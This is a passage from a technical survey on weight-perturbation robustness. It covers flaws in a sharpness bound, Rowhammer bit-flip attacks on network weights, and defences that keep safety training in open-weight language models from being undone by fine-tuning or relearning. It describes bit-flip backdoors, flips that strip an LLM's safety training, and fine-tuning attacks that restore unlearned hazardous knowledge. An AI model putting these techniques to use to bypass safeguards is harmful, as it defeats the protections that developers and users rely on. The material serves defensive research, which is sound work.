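The error comes from adapting Petzka's result to a worst-case attack. Petzka and colleagues apply the same matrix Q to every example and average the loss, so the gradient term vanishes at a minimum of the average loss. An attacker chooses a separate change for each input, so the proof would work only if every example's gradient were zero. With cross-entropy and nonzero features, this cannot happen at finite weights, because the correct class never has a probability of exactly 1.

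The counterexample gives identical inputs conflicting labels, which is unusual in image data, so Opazo also tested five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 2,048 test images, Opazo moved the features in the direction that raised the loss fastest. When the move was 0.1% of the features' length, the omitted gradient term was typically 10.6 times as large as the curvature term. The loss rose by more than the curvature term for every image on every network at moves up to 0.3%, and in 98% of cases at 1%.

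This shows that the gradient term matters in trained networks, but not that the full published bound fails for them, because the comparison leaves out the cubic term. That term can be very large when the earlier layers greatly amplify changes in the input.

### Equivalent weights with different sharpness

Opazo's other objection is to the measure itself, because the simplified version can change when the predictions do not. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes all the scores by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. Petzka's original measure also stays the same, but the simplified version changes because it depends on ‖W‖². In the two-class example, replacing the weights 1 and −1 with 101 and 99 gives the same predictions but multiplies relative sharpness by 10,001. Larger shifts can raise it without limit.

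The simplified measure remains an upper bound on Petzka's after such a shift, so the guarantee still holds, but its radius is smaller than it needs to be. Subtracting the average row from every row removes the ambiguity, and the resulting centred value is the smallest among these equivalent networks. In ordinary training the effect is modest. For five CIFAR-10 networks, relative sharpness started 10% to 12% above its centred value, and weight decay brought it closer. Setting one class's weights to zero, a common convention, gives twice the centred value on average.

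The ambiguity matters more when researchers train on the measure. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) used it to test whether networks need flatness to generalize. Opazo took pairs of networks with identical predictions, shifted one of each pair so that its relative sharpness was 100 times as large, and trained both for one step with the measure in the objective. The two networks' predictions then differed in all 45 pairs, but stayed practically the same with the centred measure. The shift is deliberately extreme, but the result shows that training on this measure depends on more than the function the network computes.

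The two objections affect the results of Walter and colleagues differently:

| Result | Effect of Opazo's critique |
|---|---|
| Closed form for relative sharpness | Correct, but equivalent networks can have different values |
| Taylor expansion that keeps the gradient term | The objection about minima does not apply; a shift of the weights can make it very loose |
| Loss bound without the gradient term | Needs a minimum of the individual example's loss, which does not exist at finite weights |
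| Robust radius for a whole dataset | Does not follow, because it assumes only a minimum of the average loss |
| Scaling experiments and flat regions around adversarial inputs | Not in dispute |

Walter and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

### The repaired bound

Opazo's repair keeps the gradient and replaces relative sharpness with a limit on the curvature everywhere. Let g be the gradient of the example's loss with respect to its features, and D the largest distance between any two rows of W. For any feature change d, the loss rises by at most

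‖g‖‖d‖ + (D²/8)‖d‖².

The second term follows from a fact about variance. Along any direction, the curvature equals the variance of the class weights under the network's probabilities, and a variance is at most a quarter of the squared range. The bound needs no minimum and no cubic term. Shifting every row by the same vector leaves both g and D unchanged. For a tolerated rise τ, the guaranteed feature radius is

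2τ / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + D²τ/2)),

and dividing by C turns it into an input radius. In Opazo's counterexample, the radius for a tolerance of 0.0001 falls from 0.030 to 0.00043.

The bound held in all 71,680 of Opazo's measurements on trained networks. It was nearly exact for the smallest feature changes, but when the change was 1% of the features' length, the bound was typically 38 times the actual rise. The tests changed the features directly, so they do not measure robustness to altered images.

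Removing the cubic term also avoids a problem that Opazo does not discuss. The weight change in the original proof has length a‖W‖, so the cubic term should grow with ‖W‖³, but the proof uses a length of a instead. In the two-class example with weights 5 and −5, suppose the feature is the input itself and an attacker changes it from 1 to −1. The loss rises by 10, but the published bound on the increase is only about 0.68, even with the gradient term restored.

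Scaling up the weights also weakens the repaired bound's guarantee, despite the apparent benefit of a flatter loss. In the same example, the feature has to move by 1 to reach the decision boundary, whatever the scale. With the original weights, the repaired bound guarantees the correct label within a radius of 0.85. Multiplying the weights by 5 makes the loss far flatter at the original input but shrinks the guaranteed radius to 0.24, because D becomes five times as large.

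## Bit flips in stored weights, and training to withstand them

SAM perturbs weights only during training, but an attacker can change a finished network's weights by flipping bits in the memory that stores them. Defending against this is the same kind of min-max problem as SAM, with a real adversary choosing v, though the adversary's changes look very different from the ones SAM trains against. The defender knows the correct weights in advance and can check whether they have changed, an advantage that is missing when an attacker alters inputs.

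### How memory faults change weights

A computer holds the weights of a running network in DRAM, memory that stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in tightly packed rows, and reading one row over and over at high speed can make charge leak from cells in nearby rows and flip their bits. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program corrupt data it has no permission to write.

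Bits also flip without an attacker. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) lists ageing, temperature changes and write errors as causes. Some designers accept a steady rate of errors so that they can save energy by running memory at a lower voltage.

A Rowhammer attacker has to run a program on the same hardware as the victim. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) assumes that the attacker shares a graphics processor (GPU) with the victim, as customers of some cloud services do, and can run programs on it without administrator rights. Choosing the most harmful bits also requires knowing the weights, but anyone can download an open model's weights.

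### Thirteen chosen bits against a hundred random ones

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) studies an attacker who knows the whole network and uses the loss gradient to find the bits that matter most. Its main example is a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, with about 11 million weights stored in 93 million bits. Flipping 13 chosen bits reduced the network's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

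Flipping some bits changes a stored weight much more than flipping others. In 8-bit two's complement, a common format, each weight is a whole number from −128 to 127 times a fixed step, and the top bit contributes −128 when it is 1. With a step of 0.01, the memory stores 0.05 as 5, or 00000101. Flipping the lowest bit gives 0.04, and flipping the second-highest gives 0.69. Flipping the top bit turns 5 into −123, giving a weight of −1.23.

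The size of the jump explains only part of the difference. One bit in eight is a top bit, so 100 random flips include about 12 top bits, almost as many bits as the attack flips in total. The attacker's advantage must therefore come largely from choosing which weights to change.

To first order, a flip that changes weight i by Δ raises the loss by about gᵢΔ, where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, so the most damaging flips combine a large jump with a steep slope. SAM would choose similarly under the 1-norm, where the best step changes only the weight with the steepest slope. Because the estimate is unreliable over such large jumps, and there are about 10⁹⁴ ways to choose 13 bits out of 93 million, Rakin and colleagues' search finds a very damaging set but not necessarily the worst one. Even fewer flips might be enough.

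Later attacks aim for specific errors rather than a general collapse. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) uses bit flips to push inputs towards a class the attacker chooses. *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) inserts a backdoor, which makes the network misbehave only when an input contains a particular trigger. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) changes the answer for a single chosen image. The original attack would quickly show up as a drop in overall accuracy, but these might not.

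### Attacks on real memory

On a real chip, an attacker can flip bits only in cells that are weak enough, and a given cell may flip from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0. *DeepHammer* (2020) therefore starts from a profile of the cells in the victim's memory that can be flipped, and skips any weight bit that it cannot match to one of them.

Hammering also flips cells that the attacker did not intend to change. Fei (2026), in *ROBBIN*, explains that backdoors designed without accounting for these extra flips are unreliable, and that the results vary from chip to chip. ROBBIN fits the backdoor to all the flips a particular chip will produce. On two CIFAR-10 networks and three ordinary DDR4 memory chips, the trigger worked close to 90% of the time, while accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%.

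Lin and colleagues used Rowhammer on Nvidia GPUs, where most large networks run. They found only eight bits they could flip across four banks (sections of the memory) of an RTX A6000, a workstation card. They attacked five ImageNet networks with weights in FP16, a 16-bit floating-point format. They tried each flip 50 times, moving the network in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight. The table gives the lowest accuracy in 50 attempts for two of the flips.

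| Network | No flip | Flip in the top exponent bit | Flip in a mantissa bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

The exponent of a floating-point number sets its scale, and the mantissa sets its digits. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an FP16 weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.05 becomes about 3,276. The mantissa flip in the table changes a weight near 0.05 by at most 0.002.

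This attacker chose only the position of the bit and flipped it in randomly selected weights. Eight such flips were enough, on average, to destroy over 99% of the networks' accuracy. Lin and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation in which almost half of all weights were vulnerable to a single flip of this kind. The number format therefore determines how much the attacker has to know. A dozen random top-bit flips did little damage to the 8-bit network, while in FP16 one flip in a random weight can be enough.

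Lin and colleagues found no flips on two other cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080. But in August 2026 the same group published a much stronger attack, GPUThor. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with error correction off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. At the highest rate, about one bit in 22,000 can flip, so a network of 93 million bits would cover about 4,000 flippable cells. At GPUHammer's rate, it would usually cover none. GPUThor therefore gives an attacker far more chances to find an important bit stored in a weak cell.

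### Language models

*SBFA* (2025) reports that a single well-chosen bit flip can reduce a large language model's accuracy to nearly zero, even though such a model has thousands of times as many bits as a ResNet-18. A flip found using one task also does damage on others. The critical bits lie in many different layers and types of parameter, so protecting a few sensitive layers would not be enough.

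*TFL* (2026) names Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 among the model families that this attack broke. It also describes PrisonBreak, which needs fewer than 25 bit flips to bypass a model's safety training. The model keeps working after the flips, but it produces harmful content.

Earlier bit-flip attacks on language models tend to make them produce obvious nonsense. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lowers performance on tasks while keeping the text natural, so that users are less likely to notice. These results mostly concern how few bits an attacker needs to flip. Whether a particular attacker can flip them depends on the memory chip and on where the model is stored in it.

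### The attacker's set and SAM's set

Bit flips and SAM's perturbation are both changes v to the weight vector, so their sizes can be compared. The table is for a network of 11 million weights stored in the 8-bit format with a step of 0.01.

| | SAM, ρ = 0.05, spread evenly | One flip of a top bit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | 11 million | 1 |
| Change to each | about 0.000015 | 1.28 |
| Euclidean length | 0.05 | 1.28 |
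| Sizes allowed | Any, up to the total length | Fixed by the stored bits |

A single bit flip moves the weights about 26 times as far as the largest perturbation SAM considers. SAM typically changes a weight by about 1/660 of a quantization step, so rounding the perturbed weights back to 8 bits would return nearly all of them to their original values. The attacker changes a few weights by large, discrete amounts, while SAM makes tiny, continuous changes across nearly all the weights.

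AWP allows larger changes, but still not one as large as the flip. In a layer with a million weights of size 0.05, the weight vector has length 50, so γ = 0.01 allows a change of length up to 0.5.

Enlarging SAM's radius enough would put a bit flip inside the ball that SAM searches. But under the 2-norm, the inner search would still spread the perturbation over all the weights in proportion to their gradients, so it would almost never produce a change that resembles a flip.

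A set that limits each weight separately fits no better. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, let every weight move by up to ε. Instead of searching for the worst change, they bound its effect and train on the bound. For the last layer, the gap between two classes' scores can shrink by at most

2ε‖z‖₁,

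where z is the vector of features entering the layer. To include a top-bit flip, ε has to be 1.28. With 512 features all equal to 1, the bound is then about 1,311, because it allows for every weight jumping at once. One real flip can change the gap by only 1.28, and 13 flips by 16.6. Training to satisfy the larger bound would ask the network to withstand an attack that nobody can carry out.

### Training on the faults themselves

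The alternative is to train on the faults themselves. Deodhare, Vidyasagar and Keerthi did this in 1998, more than twenty years before SAM, by treating fault tolerance as a minimax problem. They defined a fault as the loss of one hidden unit along with its weights. A network with 20 hidden units has only 20 such faults, so training can check them all and find the exact worst case.

For bit flips, the corresponding problem is

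min over w of [ max over S of L(w with the bits in S flipped) ],

where S is any set of at most k bits. In one respect this is easier than SAM's problem. For a fixed S, a small change in a weight usually leaves the size of its jump the same, so the perturbation has no derivative to drop. (The exceptions are weights about to round to a different stored value.) One can take the gradient at the flipped weights and apply it to the original ones, as SAM does, without the error that SAM makes. The difficulty is the search, which has 93 million choices even when k = 1.

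Rakin and colleagues tried a version of this, training on one chosen flip per batch, but it did not make their network harder to attack. A plausible reason is that the network can become less sensitive to that flip while many others remain just as harmful. FGSM training can fail in the same way.

Training on random bit flips replaces the maximum loss in sharpness-aware minimization with an average over flips. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) flips random bits during training, computes the gradient with the faulty weights, and applies the update to a clean floating-point copy. Earlier methods trained on a fixed pattern of errors from one chip. Training with new random errors at each step produces robustness that carries over to other chips and voltages, including higher voltages, where errors are rarer.

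Here the network must withstand random errors, so the right training objective is the average loss over random errors, even though random weight noise did little for the test accuracy that SAM and AWP aim to improve. *FAT* (2020) injected errors while training a small CIFAR-10 network with one-bit weights. Accuracy stayed above 80% whichever single channel failed, and low rates of injected error also improved accuracy when nothing failed. Training took no more epochs than usual.

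Some networks reportedly tolerate far higher error rates. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) trains networks to work with stuck bits, which keep one value whatever the computer writes to them. A VGG-13 on CIFAR-10 tolerated faults in 20% of its bits with 4-bit weights and 30% with 3-bit weights. A 4-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet also tolerated 20%.

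These rates are a poor guide to how well a network withstands an attacker, for two reasons. A stuck bit does no harm when it already has the right value, which happens about half the time. And if the positions of the stuck bits are known, as this method assumes, each weight can take the nearest value that its working bits allow. Suppose the top bit of our 8-bit weight is stuck at 1, so the weight can hold only negative numbers. The nearest value to 0.05 is then −0.01, an error of 0.06. An attacker who flips the same bit after training causes an error of 1.28. A network can therefore tolerate faults in a fifth of its bits and still fail when an attacker flips 13 chosen bits.

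### Making each flip do less damage

Designers can also shrink the attacker's set of possible perturbations by changing how memory represents the weights. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* multiplies the weights by a constant before storing them and divides by it when reading them back, which also divides any error from a bit flip. If no weight exceeds 0.1, for example, the 8-bit format above leaves most of its range unused. Multiplying by 12 turns 0.05 into 0.60, a top-bit flip turns this into −0.68, and dividing by 12 gives −0.057. The error is 0.107, compared with 1.28 without scaling.

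*Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations* (2024) passes the weights through a nonlinear function that suppresses large deviations when the weights are read. It trains or fine-tunes the network with that function in place.

The largest weight limits how much scaling can help, because the stored range has to include it. Weight clipping removes this obstacle by capping the size of weights during training. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), by Stutz and colleagues, combines clipping with more robust quantization and training on either random or adversarially chosen bit flips. The combination is meant to make the hardware more secure and more energy-efficient.

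Clipping shrinks the errors and also makes the network more redundant. Training with cross-entropy favors large differences between the scores, and a network with small weights can produce them only by using many weights at once, which limits the damage from an error in any one of them. Suppose ten inputs all equal 1 and the score is the sum of the weights. A single weight of 1 and nine zeros give a score of 1, and so do ten weights of 0.1. In the first case, the 8-bit range has to reach 1, and flipping the top bit of the large weight reduces the score to about zero. In the second, the range only has to reach 0.1, so one such flip reduces the score to 0.9, and it takes ten to reduce it to zero.

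When weights are binary, each either a or −a, every bit flip changes a weight by the same amount, 2a. *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) describes two defences, training with binary weights and a milder version called piece-wise clustering, which pulls the weights towards two values without forcing them to equal either. With these defences, Rakin's attack needed 19.3 times as many flips as on an undefended network to reduce a ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 11%, and 480.1 times as many for a VGG-11.

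Such factors measure how hard one kind of attack is and do not guarantee protection. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* tested piece-wise clustering against an attack with a different goal, changing the class of one chosen image. The defence raised the number of flips needed, but the attack still succeeded every time. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) reports the same outcome on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Doubling the network's width also raised the number of flips, though by less than clustering did, and did not stop the attack.

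In both tests, running the search on the defended network was enough, without an attack designed to defeat clustering. If a factor of 19.3 applied to the earlier ResNet-18, the attack would need about 250 flips instead of 13. That would have been a serious obstacle on a card with eight known weak cells, but it is a smaller one on a card with thousands of weak cells in the memory that holds the network.

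### Would a flatter network help?

Direct tests of SAM-trained networks against chosen flips are hard to find, so the case that flatness protects against them rests on related evidence. Near a minimum, a flip that changes a weight by Δ raises the loss by at most about ½λΔ², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Foret and colleagues measured λ at about 24 for a network trained without SAM and 1.0 for one trained with it. For Δ = 1.28, this bound would fall from 19.7 without SAM to 0.8 with it.

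This would be a large improvement if the loss stayed quadratic that far from the minimum. But SAM trains on weight changes of length 0.05, and the loss may have a different shape at 26 times that distance. Kim and colleagues found that the gradient's direction changes considerably even within SAM's ball.

The better evidence concerns small changes to almost every weight. Watts and colleagues found that a language model pretrained with SAM lost 40% less of its performance when they rounded its weights to four bits. Rounding spreads small changes across the weights, as SAM's perturbation does, so we would expect this result from the geometry. It suggests that SAM might help with frequent errors in the low bits, though these are the least harmful errors.

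The results are less encouraging for worst-case directions. Stutz and colleagues found that even AWP, which trains against adversarial weight changes, left the robust loss sharp in those directions. If one-step training leaves a network vulnerable to a more careful search over nearly the same set of weight changes, it seems unlikely to protect against a search over bit flips, which form a very different set.

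The same study found that weight clipping, which Stutz and colleagues had used against bit errors, also made adversarially trained networks flatter and more robust to altered inputs. This hints that making a network robust to random weight changes may also help it withstand deliberately chosen input changes. But clipping is also a form of regularization, which may improve both kinds of robustness without one causing the other.

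Two things could distort the results of the missing test. SAM may change the range of the weights, and with it how much each flip changes a weight, so a fair comparison has to separate this effect from flatness. Very large scores can also make the loss gradient round to zero, which would stop a flip search that follows the gradient, just as it stops PGD, even though the harmful bits would still be there. The test should therefore include an attack that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

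### Checking the weights

The weights of a deployed network should never change, so a computer can check them for bit flips by calculating a checksum, a short number that depends on all the stored bits. If the checksum no longer matches, the computer can reload the weights from a clean copy. This defense isn't available against adversarial images, because the defender has no clean copy of each image to compare against. The checksum works regardless of how much damage a flip does, so the geometry that defeats SAM has no effect on it. However, the network can still give wrong answers between checks.

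Error-correcting memory (ECC) works continuously, using extra bits stored with each chunk of data. On the GPUs in these experiments, it can correct one flipped bit per chunk and detect two. Lin and colleagues report that switching it on stops GPUHammer. ECC takes up 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, which is why many systems run without it.

GPUThor showed the limits of this protection. Across the four cards, the attack produced 387 chunks with two flipped bits and two chunks with three. ECC can mistake a triple error for a single one and silently change the data to another wrong value. With ECC on, one day of hammering a single bank of an RTX A6000 caused 11 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that it missed. According to The Hacker News, each detected error stops every program on the card. For stored weights, ECC therefore turned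 most of the remaining corruption into crashes, which are disruptive but easier to notice than wrong values.

According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the researchers say a complete fix needs new hardware, with either codes that correct several bits or the defences now specified for newer DDR5 memory. Until then, they advise owners not to share a GPU between customers who don't trust each other, and to treat a sudden rise in corrected errors as a sign of attack. Nvidia saw no bit flips on cards with two other memory types, GDDR6X and HBM2e.

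Other methods put the protection inside the network's own data. *MILR* (2020) recovers the original values of corrupted layers, and describes an earlier scheme that uses one bit of each 8-bit weight to store an error-correcting code. *SANAI* (2026) hides check bits for the most sensitive weights inside less sensitive ones in other layers, which requires no extra memory or retraining. It also notes that training-based defences can make a network tolerate damage but cannot restore the original weights.

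Detecting an error helps even when nothing can correct it. *MILR* mentions a method that sets faulty weights to zero, which for our weight of 0.05 replaces an error of 1.28 with one of 0.05. *Training Modern Deep Neural Networks for Memory-Fault Robustness* (2019) describes a related technique that masks faulty bits so that an error can only make a weight smaller. Training could then be useful, because the remaining errors are small enough for a redundant network to tolerate. Training also makes sense for low-voltage chips, where errors occur constantly and conventional ECC would use some of the energy saved by lowering the voltage.

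None of these defences is enough if the attacker takes over the machine. GPUThor can do this even with ECC switched on. It corrupts the tables that control memory access instead of corrupting the weights directly. The attacker can then rewrite every weight and disable the checksum, so limits on the number or size of the changes no longer apply.

Attackers can also tamper with a running model without flipping bits. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, October 2026) reports work by the security company Eclypsium. According to *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), the researchers altered a model's weights remotely, and the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would not notice it. Nvidia replied that strong protection of memory access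 blocks this attack.

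## Weights that others can fine-tune: keeping safety training in place

A checksum can reveal tampering with a deployed model, but it doesn't help once the developer has published the weights, because anyone can change a copy and run it on their own computer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that the developer of an open-weight model also can't control who uses it or filter its inputs and outputs. The only safeguards left are in the weights, which the user can change.

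The usual way to change a model's weights is fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen dataset. According to *TamperBench* (2026), fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can stop a language model from refusing harmful requests, and even harmless data can weaken its safeguards. Companies that keep their weights private but sell fine-tuning as a service face a similar problem. They can screen customers' data, but attackers can disguise harmful examples to get past the screening.

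### Fine-tuning as a weight perturbation

Suppose an attacker starts from the released weights w₀ = w and takes T gradient steps on a loss L_att, such as the cross-entropy on harmful answers. The total change to the weights is

v = −η [ ∇L_att(w₀) + … + ∇L_att(w_(T−1)) ].

Like SAM's perturbation, v usually consists of small changes to many weights. But no fixed radius limits its length, because the attacker chooses η and T after the developer releases the model.

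Let L_safe be a loss that is low when the model behaves safely, and L_keep its loss on ordinary tasks. The developer's problem is

min over w of { [ max over v in V(w) of L_safe(w + v) ] + λL_keep(w) },

where V(w) contains every change that an attacker could afford to make by fine-tuning from w. The last term is essential, since a model with random weights would be very hard to misuse but also useless.

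Fine-tuning reduces L_att, whereas SAM's inner search is meant to maximize L_safe. When someone trains on harmless data, L_att may have nothing to do with safety, and the damage to safety training is then a side effect.

### Making the forget loss flat

Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as expertise that would help someone make a biological weapon. Unlearning methods train the model on a forget set of text about the unwanted subject and a retain set of other text. A relearning attack tries to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, often on a small part of the forget set.

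Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, use SAM to make unlearning harder to reverse. Their objective is

min over w of { [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(w + v) ] + λL_retain(w) }.

SAM's usual ascent step, with ρ = 0.01, applies only to the forget loss. The retain loss adds an ordinary gradient at w, so each update takes three gradients instead of two.

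Their main forget loss is negative preference optimization (NPO). If a passage is r times as likely under the current model as under the original one, its NPO loss is

(2/β) log(1 + r^β),

which approaches zero as the passage becomes less likely. For a single passage, SAM's ascent step points in the same direction as the first plain gradient step of an attacker who trains on that passage, because both steps raise its log-probability as fast as possible.

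However, a flat forget loss does not guarantee a flat loss for the attacker. Suppose unlearning makes each token of a 200-token passage about 2.7 times less likely, so that r = e^(−200). With β = 0.05, the slope of the NPO loss with respect to the passage's log-probability is only 0.00009. An attacker might instead use the total cross-entropy, whose slope still has size 1. Fan and colleagues found that SAM smoothed the cross-entropy around the unlearned model, but they plotted it along random directions, which can hide sharpness in the directions an attacker would take.

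### Before and after relearning

The main tests used Zephyr-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, and the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%. The table gives accuracy on these questions, where lower is better, and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Two other unlearning methods are GradDiff, which raises the loss on the forget set, and RMU, which pushes the model's internal representations of that text towards a random vector.

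| Method | MMLU | WMDP before relearning | After 20 examples, one epoch | After 60 examples, one epoch | After 20 examples, three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| GradDiff | 43% | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| GradDiff with SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 56% | 47% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

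SAM slowed relearning in every case but did not prevent it. After relearning on 60 examples, models unlearned with NPO recovered 29 points with SAM and 37 without it. SAM had little effect on MMLU scores. The unlearning method mattered far more, with RMU scoring 13 points higher than NPO.

SAM helped RMU least, perhaps partly because it perturbed too few layers. RMU changes only three of the model's 32 layers, while the attacker can change all of them. Perturbing seven layers instead of three during unlearning made the model more robust.

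The gains were smaller on MUSE, a benchmark that includes forgetting the Harry Potter books. Both NPO and NPO with SAM reduced the score for verbatim recall from 99.6 to zero. Relearning raised it to 67.5 without SAM and 58.4 with it. Unlearning with either method also lowered the model's score on knowledge it was supposed to keep, from 67.0 to about 35.

The choice of radius involved a trade-off between resisting relearning and retaining other knowledge. At ρ = 0.001, verbatim recall after relearning was no lower than without SAM. At ρ = 0.1, it fell to 53.0, but retained knowledge dropped to 23.9. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) tries to reduce this loss of knowledge by removing the part of the forget gradient that lies along the retain gradient.

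Random weight noise worked better here than it had in AWP. On WMDP, it limited accuracy after relearning to 35% with 20 examples and matched SAM at 50% with 40 examples. SAM did much better when relearning ran for three epochs, limiting accuracy to 41%, compared with 58% for random noise. Fan and colleagues also attacked the models with adversarial prompts, which restored much of the forgotten knowledge in the NPO model but none in the versions trained with SAM or random noise. This is some evidence that tolerance to weight changes can carry over to input changes, although it comes from one kind of prompt attack on one benchmark.

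### Simulating the attack during training

Instead of perturbing the weights once, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, run short fine-tuning attacks inside training. Their method, TAR, starts from a model that already has a safeguard and minimizes

the average over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(w)) + λL_keep(w).

Here attack(w) denotes the weights after 64 steps of simulated fine-tuning, and L_TR is a loss that training should keep low even after the attack. TAR computes the gradient of L_TR at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as SAM does. Danskin's theorem would not justify this step even if the simulation were perfect, because the attacker minimizes its own loss instead of maximizing L_TR.

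The choice of L_TR strongly affected how much of an attack the model could obstruct. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to have a high cross-entropy after each attack, it learned to obstruct only the first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered. When they instead trained it to make its predictions as uncertain as possible, it obstructed the whole simulated attack.

TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives average accuracy on WMDP. General knowledge is measured by accuracy on MMLU, excluding subjects related to the restricted one.

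| Subject and method | General knowledge | WMDP before attacks | WMDP after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, no defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology, RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biology, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Cybersecurity, no defence | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR was far more resistant than RMU in these tests, but it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points across three subjects. TAR did less well at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

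### Perturbing representations and limiting the harmful gradient

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) designed *Vaccine*, a defence for companies that sell fine-tuning. They found that harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's hidden embeddings, the vectors it computes between layers, and suggest that this shift breaks its safety training. Vaccine therefore applies SAM's procedure to the embeddings while the model learns to refuse. One pass finds the perturbation that most raises the loss on safe answers, and a second trains the model with that perturbation in place. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) perturbs only some layers, because storing a perturbation for every layer takes a lot of memory.

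*Booster* (2024) aims to slow the attacker's progress. Let L_h be the loss on harmful answers and g_h its gradient. In addition to the ordinary safety loss, Booster penalizes

L_h(w) − L_h(w − αg_h/‖g_h‖),

the amount by which one harmful step of length α would reduce L_h. To first order this equals α‖g_h‖, so Booster is a gradient-norm penalty on the attacker's loss. As with SAM's penalty, a small gradient at w does not mean that the gradient stays small further away.

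### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

SAM's radius of 0.01 is tiny compared with the distance that ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights. On its first step, the Adam optimizer moves each weight by about the learning rate, almost regardless of the gradient's size. With 7 billion weights and a learning rate of 0.00001, that step has a length of about 0.84, or 84 times SAM's radius. Many runs start with a lower learning rate, and later steps partly cancel, so the distance does not grow by 0.84 per step. Even so, a full fine-tuning run can easily move the weights outside the ball that SAM searches.

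*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that NPO moved the weights of a one-billion-parameter model by 0.75 and those of a three-billion-parameter model by 1.5. An attacker would have to move the weights 75 to 150 times SAM's radius to reverse those changes exactly, but may not need to return to the original weights.

TAR and Booster specify the number of fine-tuning steps they train against, which is 64 for TAR and one for Booster. Vaccine's radius applies to embeddings, so it can't be compared directly with a distance in weight space.

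A larger distance is not automatically safer. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work in which unlearning that moved the weights further was harder to reverse. But Chen and colleagues found only a weak relation, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance and the amount of knowledge recovered. Their own measure, based on whether unlearning changed the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, had a correlation of −0.78.

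The attacker's data determines which weights fine-tuning can change. In a linear layer, a weight's gradient is proportional to the activation of its input. If that input is inactive on all the attacker's data, fine-tuning doesn't change the weight, however long it runs. Fine-tuning can therefore move the weights far in some directions and hardly at all in others, whereas SAM's ball extends equally in every direction. Inactive inputs protect less when the attacker has examples from the forget set, because those examples activate them again.

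### Tests with longer relearning

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested SAM against much longer attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. Each attack fine-tuned an unlearned model on 80% of the forget set for up to 100 epochs. The table gives the highest accuracy on the other 20% after relearning, smoothed over several epochs. MLP Breaking disrupts the outputs of layers thought to store facts, and CIR removes from each update the directions that many texts share.

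| Unlearning method | Cybersecurity, without SAM | Cybersecurity, with SAM | Biology, without SAM | Biology, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 57.1% | 57.7% | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 53.5% | 49.8% | 49.0% |
| RMU and CIR | 50.5% | 49.2% | 47.6% | 33.0% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 47.4% | 58.8% | 48.5% |
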